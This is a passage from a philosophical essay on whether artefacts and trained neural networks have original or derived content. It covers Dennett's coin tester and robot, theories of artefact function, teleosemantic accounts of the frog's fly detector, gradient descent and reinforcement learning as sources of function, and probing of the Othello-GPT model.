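He tried to weaken the contrast between people and machines with a story. Suppose you want to experience life in the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for some four hundred years, and you cannot count on your descendants to provide them. You could put it in a fixed installation with plenty of sunlight and water, but then it could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy, and you go to sleep inside it.

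Since you cannot give it orders, the robot must make its own plans. It needs to recognise sources of energy, and perhaps to make alliances with robots guarding other sleepers. It will set itself lesser goals, some of which may take a century and turn out to be foolish. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you. The robot also monitors its own states and can report what it takes them to be about, which the coin tester could not do. Yet it exists only because you wanted to stay alive. If no artefact can have original content, however sophisticated, then the robot has none.

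Dennett then argues that people are in the same position as the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines for their genes. A woman may care about many things that do nothing for her genes, just as the robot may stray from its mission, but she exists only because her ancestors' bodies were good at passing on genes. If the robot's content is derived because the robot was designed to serve something else, then human content is derived too.

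Dretske avoided this conclusion by allowing that the robot could have content of its own. He wrote to Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when it was made. Like the rat in the box, the robot would first have to learn from what happened to it. This is a large concession, because it makes original content depend on whether a thing has learned rather than on whether somebody made it.

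Dennett, following Fodor, objected that any moment at which learning ends and the meanings become fixed would be arbitrary. He also argued that if trial and error in one lifetime can give a state its own function, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same for an innate state. Dretske was willing to say that there are no innate beliefs. That answer is consistent, but it is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a newly hatched bird can already be right or wrong about something.

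### Whether evolution can pass content on

The coin tester gets its content from people, whose intentions already have content. Natural selection has no intentions, and Dennett says it contains no representation at all. He replies that selection can still favour a trait for one reason rather than another. Hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because they beat rhythmically, although they do both. He thinks this is a good place for the derivation of content to stop, since a source that had meanings of its own would need a further source for them.

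The reply deals with the regress, but it changes what "derived" means. People can give content to a printed sentence because they already have thoughts for it to express. Since natural selection has no thoughts, the content of human thoughts would not depend on anyone's interpretation or purposes, and would be original even on Dennett's account of their history. Natural selection represents nothing, so it has no content that could be original, although Dennett writes that if any intentionality is original, that of natural selection "deserves the honor".

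The story does support a different conclusion, that content could be original without being intrinsic. Van Moer complains that many philosophers confuse original with intrinsic intentionality. One way to separate them is to call a content intrinsic only if a state would have it whatever its history and surroundings. The content of the tester's state is not intrinsic, because the move to Panama changed it. If the content of human thoughts depends on how human beings evolved, it is not intrinsic either, and people have no guaranteed authority about what their own thoughts mean.

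Dennett goes further and claims that when two accounts of a function are equally well supported, no deeper fact decides between them. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes. All of it so far has been methane, and the tribe knows no chemistry. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call that glug too. Nothing they have said or done settles whether "glug" means methane or any gas in the wider family that includes both, so Dennett thinks there is no fact about whether they are mistaken. This may be right about glug, but the robot does not show that it is true in general, because content that depends on history can be definite if the history is definite.

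Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, denies that selection explains function in the same way a designer does. If someone designs a computer to do a certain calculation, that is enough to explain why the computer has that function. But selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, so explaining the function of her heart also requires explaining why it is the same type of thing as theirs. Similarity of form is not enough, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Shared descent is not enough either, because an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian are related by descent but are different types of limb. Appealing to a shared function would be circular, since the function is what needs explaining. Nanay concludes that the computer's content is derived in a way that human content is not.

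The circle may be avoidable. One can treat the foreleg and the wing as parts of a single line of copies in which selection came to favour flying over walking, and say that the wing's function depends on what selection has favoured since then. This refers to selection without presupposing any functions. Mass-produced artefacts also raise a version of Nanay's problem. The tester may be stamped "Model A Two-Bitser", but knowing its type does not settle what it is for after the move. Nanay's conclusion still looks correct for the simpler reason that a programmer, unlike selection, has intentions.

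### Designers, users and copies

Dennett's verdicts on the coin tester also depend on what gives an artefact its function. A common view is that the designer's intention does. The engineers meant the tester to detect US quarters, so on this view every quarter-balboa it accepts is a mistake, even after twenty years of working well in Panama.

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, gives several examples of functions that makers did not plan. Carmakers designed a socket for cigarette lighters, and drivers now use it mainly to power other devices. Edison thought of the phonograph as a machine for dictation, among other things, and long resisted selling it for music. People sometimes find uses even for a device's defects. Baird (2002), in *Thing Knowledge*, mentions that people used photomultiplier tubes, which detect light, to jam radar because of the so-called black current the tubes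 produced, a use their designers had never intended.

Eaton also objects that transferring a maker's goals into a lifeless object would take something like magic. This objection is less convincing, because a function could be a relation between an object and people, just as a house can belong to someone without any trace of ownership in its bricks.

On a more flexible view, anyone can give an object a function by picking it for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on artefacts attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Karen Neander, and illustrates it with a woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe. This view fits what Dennett says about the franchise-holder. But if hammering in one nail gives a shoe a new function, it is hard to distinguish a thing's function from a passing use of it.

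Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, base functions on use plans. A use plan is a series of actions, some involving objects, that someone takes to reach a goal, such as filling a pot with water and a filter with coffee to make a fresh cup. The franchise-holder is justified in treating the detection of quarter-balboas as the tester's function only if he believes that it can detect them and that his plan for selling drinks will succeed partly because it can. He must be able to justify these beliefs, perhaps from the specifications of the two coins. He must also have explained the plan to others, such as the mechanics, or learned it from its designer.

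All of this can be true before the first coin is inserted. The first acceptance is then correct relative to the Panamanian plan and mistaken relative to the American one. Houkes and Vermaas accept this kind of relativity. On their view, an aspirin tablet is a painkiller when someone takes it for pain and a blood thinner when someone takes it to prevent clots. They limit the relativity by giving special status to socially established plans, which are usually established because recognised designers made them and passed them on. A forger might use a drinks machine to check his slugs, and a slug that gets through is a success under his plan. But the drinks company's plan is the established one, so the machine is still a drinks machine, and it is faulty if it accepts the slug.

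*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a different answer, based on histories of copying. An item can have what the paper calls a proper function in roughly two ways. It may be a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing, and exist because they did it. Or it may be the product of something that already had the function of getting that thing done, and that normally does so by producing such items. The factory kept making this model because earlier ones had picked out US quarters. A tester that leaves the factory jammed therefore still has the function of detecting quarters, although it has never detected one.

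Moving the tester to Panama does not change this history. Dennett presents his verdict about the first day as one he shares with Millikan, but choosing a tester differs from copying one. If copying alone determines function, accepting the first quarter-balboa is a mistake, even if the franchise-holder chose the tester with great care. The function changes later, if companies in Panama order more testers because the first ones accepted quarter-balboas. The new testers could be exactly like the old one and still have a different function.

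The other part of Millikan's definition might bring her closer to Dennett. She holds that intentions have functions of their own, which match what people consciously intend. An inventor's intention can therefore give a function to the first coin tester, which is not a copy of anything and may not even work. The franchise-holder's intention may do something similar, since it produced the working drinks machine in Panama that contains the tester, though not the tester itself. The short definition does not settle whether that is enough. Millikan thinks intentions get their functions from evolution, so a designer's purposes are one step in the explanation rather than its starting point.

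Beth Preston, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, keeps Millikan's account of copying but drops the functions that come from intentions. She adds role functions, which she calls system functions. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but it can also have the system function of a saucer under a potted plant. On its first day in Panama, the tester would have the proper function of detecting US quarters and the system function of detecting quarter-balboas. Preston argues that people's intentions are products of a culture of making and using things. Only someone who knows both plates and potted plants will think of putting one under the other, and presumably the franchise-holder wanted a coin tester because such machines already existed.

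Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* combines intention with copying. Either can give an artefact a function, but a clear case needs both. The person whose intention counts must have some control over the object, so nobody can turn the Eiffel Tower into a bird's nest just by thinking about it. The tester's function in the United States is a clear case because it comes from both intention and copying. On its first day in Panama, the tester has a new function through intention alone, which makes it a marginal case.

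| What fixes the function | First quarter-balboa if someone chose the tester for Panama | First quarter-balboa if the tester came by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | Mistake | Mistake |
| Use plan | Correct by the Panamanian plan, a mistake by the American plan | Mistake by the American plan, the only one there is |
| Copying alone | Mistake | Mistake |
| Intention and copying | Correct by a new but marginal function, a mistake by the old one | Mistake |

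None of these accounts supports Dennett's claim that the first acceptance after an accident means nothing. They disagree about the tester that somebody chose, and an account that combines intention with copying best explains why people hesitate over that case. The disagreement matters less over time. After years of use in Panama and several orders for more testers of the same kind, only an account based on the designer's original intention would still count every accepted quarter-balboa as a mistake.

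Other people's purposes are involved besides the owner's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle holds that being money is a function people give to things by jointly accepting them as money. If Panama withdrew the quarter-balboa overnight, the tester would detect the coins just as well in the morning, but it would no longer help the owner collect money. Accepting another quarter-balboa would be a mistake if the tester's job had been to detect payment, but not if it had been to detect that kind of coin, and the owner may never have thought about the difference.

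### Three verdicts on derived content

The argument made by Dennett's opponents does not imply that talk of the tester's errors is just metaphor, though he attributes that view to them. Searle holds that the meaning of words is derived, yet a misprinted timetable is literally wrong. Dennett quotes a biochemistry textbook that says an enzyme "corrects its own errors". This may well be a figure of speech, since nobody gave the enzyme a job. But people gave the tester the job of rejecting slugs, and its owner can open the coin box and count the ones it accepted. It is literally true that the tester accepted something it was supposed to reject, even if it may be a metaphor to say that it *perceived* a quarter.

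Derived content can instead be real but depend on people, as Dretske held about readings on instruments with assigned functions. The coin tester fits this view well. The content of its state varies with its purpose, but once the purpose is settled, we can say whether accepting a particular coin was a mistake. Dretske was right that the content makes no difference to how the tester handles the next coin, but it does in the longer run, because owners who find too many slugs adjust their testers or buy better ones.

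Dennett concludes that there is no other kind of content. That conclusion requires the robot story to show that human thoughts borrow their content, but the story shows only that they may depend on a history. Dennett also doubts that a maker's intentions settle what a thing is for. Someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and the franchise-holder may be a fool whose choice needs interpreting like any other event. But if the franchise-holder's choice settles nothing, it cannot make the first acceptance in Panama correct, as Dennett said it did. For ordinary purposes, the franchise-holder's wish for a machine that takes quarter-balboas is definite enough to make accepting a slug a mistake, whatever turns out to be true of the thoughts behind that wish.

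## A frog's fly detector and a network's weights: functions from selection

A frog's eye, unlike a coin tester or a thermometer, does not get its function from people. When something small and dark moves past, cells in the frog's visual system fire and the frog flicks out its tongue, usually catching a fly. The frog also snaps at a small dark pellet tossed past it, and most people would say that it has made a mistake. Defenders of teleosemantics think that natural selection can set the standard for what counts as a mistake without a designer, and several of them think that learning can too. If so, training might do the same for a neural network, whose weights nobody sets by hand.

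### Functions without a designer

Suppose some ancestral frogs had cells that responded to small dark moving things and triggered the tongue, while other frogs lacked them. The frogs with the cells caught more flies and left more descendants, so the cells spread. Helping to feed the frog is therefore a selected-effects function of the cells. Neander's 1991 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, adds that selection must have favoured the genes for the trait because of its past effect.

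A diseased cell keeps its function, as a soft thorn does. Selected-effects theories also separate functions from lucky side effects. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, points out that his nose helps him breathe and holds up his glasses, but only helping him breathe is its function. Functions can be lost, so some philosophers count only recent selection. A penguin's flippers descend from limbs that selection once favoured for flight, but they are no longer for flying.

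None of this settles what the firing of the cells means. A heart has a function too, and its beats are not about anything.

### Millikan, Neander and Shea on the frog

Millikan starts from the parts of the frog that use the signal. On her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. For example, when a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving saved their ancestors' lives only when there was danger, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that fires the tongue is the consumer. That mechanism spread because it got food into frogs, which it could do only when there was food where the signal placed it. The signal therefore means that there is frog food there now.

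The signal need not be reliable. Even if most splashes were false alarms, they would still mean danger as long as the true alarms had saved enough beavers. This standard is much weaker than the certainty Dretske required for indication.

Critics object that ancestral frogs needed oxygen as well as food, yet the state does not mean that there is oxygen in the air. Several interpreters reply on Millikan's behalf that a signal's content includes only conditions specific to that signal, and oxygen was present with or without it. Flies that carry a disease or have a crow standing next to them are harder cases. Snapping at these flies did not benefit ancestral frogs, so the state might seem to mean "healthy food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections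 and crows, and nothing did. But if the limits of what the eye can detect keep disease out of the content, it is not obvious why they do not keep nutrition out as well.

Neander's theory of content starts from those limits. In her sense, a visual system responds to something when that thing causes it to enter a certain state, and the state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to in this way. A fly and a pellet that look alike affect the frog's eye in the same way, so no frog was ever sensitive to nutrition, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. Light reflected from the fly also causes the state, but Neander excludes it because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the fly, not the other way round. Ganson objects that people seem to see how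 far away things are, although some visual cues to distance are only statistically related to it. In those cases, distance does not cause the visual state in the way Neander's theory requires.

Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, about which the two theories disagree. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf in that direction, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and could not recognise one. Pietroski remarks that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan accepts this and replies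 that a state need not represent what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could not represent food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer here, that the state represents red.

Shea's theory bases content on what explains a system's success at a task. The system must produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about passes. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome. Finally, the system's internal parts must stand in some useful relation to the world, such as a correlation, and the relation that explains the success determines the content. Frogs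 catch flies at many angles and distances, and the cells' correlation with food explains why this keeps the frogs fed, so on Shea's account the content of the frog's state seems closer to Millikan's "food" than to Neander's "small, dark and moving". The account does not require a clean division into producers and consumers, which is an advantage for networks, where almost every layer both receives signals and passes them on.

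### Which snaps are mistakes

Fodor used the frog to argue that selection leaves content indeterminate. Suppose that all the flies in the frog's pond are small, dark and moving, and that nothing else there is. Anything that helps the frog snap at flies then also helps it snap at small, dark, moving things, and vice versa, so we can describe the detector's function either way. If the detector's content depends on which description we choose, it is not a natural fact about the frog.

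The problem remains even if some small dark things are not flies, because selection favours a trait for a chain of effects. Neander's example is an antelope population in which haemoglobin of a new shape takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelopes climb higher and reach richer pasture, so they are better fed and leave more young. Selection favoured the new shape for all these effects. Similarly, it favoured the frog's detector for responding to small dark moving things, helping the frog catch them, and so feeding the frog.

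Millikan and Neander each have a principled reason for picking one part of the chain, while others combine parts. Nicholas Agar proposes that the state means "small, dark, moving food", which includes all the properties that made a difference to selection. Martínez proposes something like "a fly", because the natural kind explains why those properties so often occur together. The four proposals differ on which snaps are errors. The frog in the last two rows of the table has an injury to the thalamus, which makes frogs snap at all sorts of unsuitable things.

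| What the frog snaps at | "Food" (Millikan) | "Small, dark and moving" (Neander) | "Small, dark, moving food" (Agar) | "A fly" (Martínez) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| A small dark beetle on the move | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A small dark pellet in flight | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A large pale slug | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| An experimenter's hand | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

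Neander defends her column by appealing to vision science, which generally holds that animals represent a thing's visible surface features before anything deeper about it. Millikan's column instead fits an explanation of why snapping has kept frogs alive. Both explanations are good, and it is hard to see what further fact about the frog could decide between them.

Some teleosemanticists conclude that the content is indeterminate and that this is not a problem. Dennett takes this view, and Papineau once held it for creatures without beliefs and desires. Bergman argues that the frog's case resembles ordinary vagueness and gives no reason to think that human beliefs are indeterminate in the same way. This is the most plausible position on the frog. All four proposals agree about the fly and the hand, so the representation is clearly correct in some cases and clearly incorrect in others, even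 if the pellet is not a clear case of either.

### Functions from a single lifetime

Evolution is too slow to explain most of what people can think about. Garson mentions celebrities and postmodernism, which played no part in our evolutionary past. Dretske answered that learning gives an animal's states new functions, as it did for the rat that pressed a bar when a light was on. Definitions of function that require copying, such as Millikan's and the one in *Learning and Selection Processes*, do not fit this kind of learning well. It seems more accurate to say that the rat has kept one disposition and lost others than that each press of the bar is a copy of the last.

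Garson's generalised theory therefore drops the requirement. A trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more, or simply last longer, than its rivals. His main example is the synapse, a connection between nerve cells. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, and two weeks later only one does. The others have withdrawn because that one stayed. Wiesel and Hubel found evidence of similar competition in 1963. When a kitten grew up with one eye covered, most cells in its visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because kittens with both eyes covered kept cells that responded to both. Connections from the open eye must have driven out the others. Garson concludes that the function of the surviving connections is to carry visual information, since that is why they survived.

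Garson defends the theory by arguing that philosophers' reasons for accepting selected-effects functions also apply to synapses. Philosophers accept these functions because they explain why a trait is there, allow it to malfunction, and separate its function from its accidental benefits. The history of a surviving synapse meets all three conditions without any copying. Garson contrasts this history with Hebb's rule, by which a connection strengthens when one nerve cell frequently activates another. In his view, this strengthening creates no new functions, because nothing is competing.

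An obvious objection to basing functions on selection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet lasting is not the function of a rock's hardness. Garson first replied that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's prospects, and scattered rocks do not. Neander then suggested a pile in which hard rocks grind down soft ones. Garson answered that most members of a population interact with most others, whereas in a pyramid of ten rocks only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch. But rocks in a tumbler all collide, so this answer fails too. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) gives a better one. It requires the members of a population to affect each other's prospects by using a common resource, as animals do when they drink from the same pool. Rocks in a tumbler wear each other down, but they don't use up a common resource.

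Millikan can explain new functions another way, because her definition also covers the products of things that already have functions. New connections in a brain would get a derived function from the mechanism that produces them. Roloff defends such functions in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Garson accepts that they exist but finds this explanation needlessly indirect. The choice matters little for brains but a good deal for networks, because engineers built the mechanism that produces a network's weights, and a function derived from that mechanism would trace back to the engineers' purposes.

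### How a weight grows

Imagine an artificial frog that has to tell food from other things. The target t is +1 when the thing in front of it is edible and −1 when it is not. Input x₁ is +1 if the thing is small, dark and moving and −1 otherwise, and it matches the target in 90% of trials. Input x₂ is +1 if the thing is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. It matches in 50% of trials, as a coin toss would, and is independent of the first input. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

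y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

A positive y counts as "edible". The loss L, which measures how wrong the output is, is half the squared error, ½(t − y)². Training changes the weights by the rule

w ← w − η∇L.

Here ∇L, the gradient, lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves the weights downhill. The small number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For the first weight, the rule works out as

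w₁ ← w₁ + η(t − y)x₁,

and the rule for the second has x₂ in place of x₁.

Suppose η is 0.1 and both weights start at 0. A fly first appears on the right, so t = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The output is 0 and the error is 1, so w₁ rises to 0.1 and w₂ falls to −0.1. A fly then appears on the left. The output is again 0, and both weights rise by 0.1, w₁ to 0.2 and w₂ to 0.

To find the average change, multiply out the rule for w₁. Because x₁² is always 1, the change is η(tx₁ − w₁ − w₂x₁x₂). The product tx₁ is +1 in 90% of trials and −1 in the other 10%, so it averages 0.8. The product x₁x₂ averages 0 because the inputs are independent. The expected change is therefore

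η(0.8 − w₁)

for the first weight, and −ηw₂ for the second. On average, the first weight reaches about 0.52 after ten trials and 0.80 after fifty, where it settles, while the second stays at 0. Single trials continue to push both weights a little way up and down.

The first weight is large because its input carried information about the target. That was Dretske's condition for a state to get its causal role from what it indicates, and here no engineer had to know which input was useful. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, makes the same point about AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1000 categories. If a pattern of activation correlates with pictures of pandas, training tends to preserve the weights through which that pattern leads to the label "panda". Butlin notes that Dretske nevertheless wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible,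 because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning, but trained networks are both.

The information need only be present in the training examples. Suppose the engineer has only ten pictures and trains on them repeatedly. The first input matches the target in nine, and by luck the second matches in eight, with no picture on which both are wrong. The weights then settle at about 0.67 and 0.33. The second weight has grown because it reduced the error, but left and right will not help with new pictures. A selected-effects theorist should probably say that the second weight has the function of helping to identify food and performs it badly. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a mathematical result that such chance correlations between activations and properties become more common as models grow. A correlation between an activation and a property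 is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that the activation represents the property.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

A commenter on the online essay *Optimisation selective versus predictive* doubted that gradient descent is a selective process, because the other examples of selection involve variation followed by selection, while training in this example changes a single network and never chooses from a pool of candidates. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection on weights, but says the crucial difference is that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts each weight in the direction of lower loss.

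The directedness matters less than the lack of competitors. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, compares it with selective breeding, where a breeder controls how the offspring vary. The first step cannot be due to anything the weight has done, because at 0 the weight contributes nothing to the output, and the training procedure calculates what difference a change would make. Later the weight does contribute, and it stays near 0.8 because the outputs it helps to produce leave no average error that changing it would correct. Selected-effects theories concern why a trait has lasted, and they can allow it to have arisen in any way.

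Arthur also denies that selection needs competitors. Richard Dawkins had imagined something like a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each that must spell a line from *Hamlet*. Spinning every wheel once a second until the whole line comes up would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stops when it hits the right letter, the line takes about ten minutes. The single lock makes no copies, yet it accumulates successes as evolution does. Arthur proposes three conditions for cumulative selection: a system's features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and each new state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. He argues that a network meets them because training picks examples at random, large errors produce large changes, and the learning rate keeps each step small.

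These conditions are too weak to confer functions. A marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking moves at random, stays longer near the bottom than on the sides, and never jumps far, but lying at the bottom is not its function. A weight therefore needs more than persistence to have a function.

Garson's condition would require weights to compete for a common resource. In the artificial frog they do not, because on average neither weight affects the other. If the engineer replaces the second input with another camera that always agrees with the first, the expected change in each weight becomes η(0.8 − w₁ − w₂). The more one weight grows, the less error remains for the other to reduce, so the remaining error is a shared resource, much like the pool from which Garson's animals drink. If both weights start at 0, each settles at 0.4. If the first is already at 0.8 when the engineer adds the second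 camera, the second weight stays at 0, although its input is just as informative.

Large networks are usually closer to the case with two matching cameras. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the change in any one weight depends on the weights across the whole network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also finds competitors among the many random weights a large network starts with. Gradient descent then amplifies the useful patterns and weakens the rest. Many weights may therefore pass Garson's test. Still, it would be strange if the first camera's weight had no function until someone installed a second camera.

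Shea's approach avoids this result because he counts learning from feedback as an independent source of functions. As Butlin puts it, training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. Persisting because of an effect is not enough to give something a function. A hole in a gas pipe might go unmended because the fumes overcome every repairer, but overcoming repairers is not the hole's function. Shea therefore lists the processes that produce functions instead of giving one general definition. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly. Training clearly belongs on the list, although a list is less satisfying than a definition.

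Hebb's rule, which uses no feedback, would change each of the artificial frog's weights by η times the product of its input and the output. On average, this is ηw₁ for the first weight and ηw₂ for the second. If both weights start at 0.1, they grow equally fast even though only one input is useful, because nothing about food affects which weight grows. In gradient descent, the target does affect this, so we can explain a weight's size by what it does for the network's answers. Gradient descent is at best an unusual kind of selection, but it supports the same kind of explanation, which is what a theory of functions needs.

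Garson argues that minds can take part in a selection process, as when animals choose their mates, without the resulting function depending on what anyone now thinks. A peacock's tail would still be for attracting peahens even if peahens stopped caring about tails. This suggests that the function of the weight on the first camera need not be the engineer's, even though an engineer chose the target, because the weight has the same history whether or not anyone remembers the project. Wrong labels are a greater difficulty. If the engineer marked a poisonous beetle as edible, the weights grew by matching the labels rather than the facts about food, and it is unclear whether the network is wrong to count such beetles as edible.

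### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning looks more like selection. In the example above, the feedback after each trial was the correct answer. A system that learns by reinforcement receives only a score for what it did, so it has to try different responses. Suppose the artificial frog now snaps on some trials and holds still on others, more or less at random, and gets a point whenever it catches food. Training makes the responses that earned points more likely in similar circumstances. The probabilities of snapping and holding still must add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. The two responses are real variants in competition, and Garson's account of trial-and-error learning applies to them directly.

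The reward can come later than the action. Butlin describes DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. It estimates a value Q for each action a in each state s, and adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount on future reward. If a move scores nothing and has an estimated value of 0, but leads to a position whose best move is worth 10, then with a discount of 0.9 the difference is 9 and the estimate for the first move goes up. The system comes to repeat that move because of what it makes possible afterwards. Butlin argues that this makes such systems agents with goals, while AlexNet only has the function of classifying images.

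The contrast is smaller for individual weights. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that the same learning from evaluative feedback underlies both language models and game-playing agents, and that they differ mainly in how much work it takes to generate the feedback. In DQN the actions compete, but the weights change by small corrections, as they do in AlexNet. If these corrections gave weights no function in AlexNet, it is hard to see how they could do so in DQN.

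### Working properly and being right

Hutto and Myin accept most of this story about selection but deny that it explains content. They grant that selection can shape a state to respond to some feature of the world and guide behaviour towards it. They think this makes the frog sensitive to flies but gives none of its states the function of "saying that 'things stand thus and so'". A cell that fires at a pellet may fail to do its job, as a weak heart does, without being false. They call the task of explaining truth in terms of such sensitivity the Hard Problem of Content, and think that only creatures with social practices have states with content.

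Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply on Millikan's behalf. They agree that adding a function to a correlation does not yield truth conditions, and allow that this objection may apply to Dretske's and Neander's theories. But Millikan's theory also includes a rule that pairs each possible signal with a condition. In her favourite example, the honey bee's dance, the length and direction of one part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, so each possible dance corresponds to a place, even if no bee has ever performed it. The rule is the correspondence that must hold if the dance is to guide other bees to food as past dances did, rather than a summary of where bees have found nectar.

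This reply answers the comparison with the heart because it separates whether the dance is correct from whether the flight succeeds. Bees that follow a mistaken dance may still find other flowers, and bees that follow a correct one may be eaten by a bird on the way. One can refuse to call this correctness truth, but the dance still has a correctness condition in the sense that matters for thermometers and chatbots.

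Hutto and Myin also demand that a theory explain how a state represents its object *as* one thing and not another, since a person can think of Venus as the morning star without thinking of it as the evening star. Selection does not seem to account for such distinctions. Mann and Pain answer that Millikan does not need them, because she explains the puzzles about Venus in another way. That seems fair, at least for frogs and bees, since a frog can be wrong about whether there is food in front of it without having two ways of thinking about food.

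The artificial frog has the beginnings of such a rule. After training, it gives only two outputs, 0.8 and −0.8, which correspond to "edible" and "not edible". If an engineer connects the output to a mechanical tongue and the machine depends on what it catches, the rule explains its successes much as it does for the bees. If the network only labels photographs, people use its outputs, although later layers of a larger network may still use the states of earlier ones. A model trained only to predict text controls no such device, and training adjusts its weights so that its predictions match the next token, whatever that token is about.

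## Models trained only to predict: Othello moves and ordinary text

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. They wanted to know whether such a network only memorises patterns in the records or also forms an internal representation of the game. Othello suits this purpose because anyone with the list of moves can work out where every disc should be and check the network's internal state against that.

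### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, each named by a letter for its row and a number for its column. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black opens at C5, directly above D5, the white disc on D5 lies between two black ones and turns black. White can then reply only at C4, C6 or E6.

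Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 squares that start empty its own token, so a game is a sequence of up to 60 tokens. They used two sets of games. One had about 140,000 championship games, and the other had 20 million training games that a computer generated by choosing legal moves at random. The network trained on the random games had an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for a network trained on the championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one.

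The network had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, leaving out all those that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games not in its training data was still only 0.02%. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses this result against the view that language models are look-up tables, which store each input beside its output. Such a table has no output for an input it does not store, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 13.

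### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues looked for the board with probes, like the classifiers that tell from a model's activations whether a subject is singular or plural. They trained the probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and tested them on activations left out of the probes' training. A linear probe scores each answer with a weighted sum of the 512 activations at one layer and picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has another layer of units between the activations and the scores, so it can find more complicated patterns.

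A powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, so Li and colleagues also trained probes on a network with random weights. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time on the trained network, not much better than their 27% on the random one. The nonlinear probes' error rate fell to 1.7% on the trained network but never below 25% on the random one. That difference must be due to training.

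Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had done so badly. Researchers had trained the probes to find black and white discs, but the network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" on the next turn, so no single weighted sum picks out black discs on every turn. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, and these probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer.

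If these states have content, it is therefore more likely to be "the player to move has a disc here" than "there is a black disc here". Nanda and colleagues warn that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be described as a complicated representation of distance or a simple representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law. The rest of the network can help to decide between these descriptions. If later layers use the value directly as the squared distance, the second description explains more.

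### Changing the board inside the network

A successful probe shows only that the activations carry information about the board. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a network can contain "leftover" information that its later computations never use. Similarly, the length of the railway rail carried information about temperature before anyone used it to tell the temperature.

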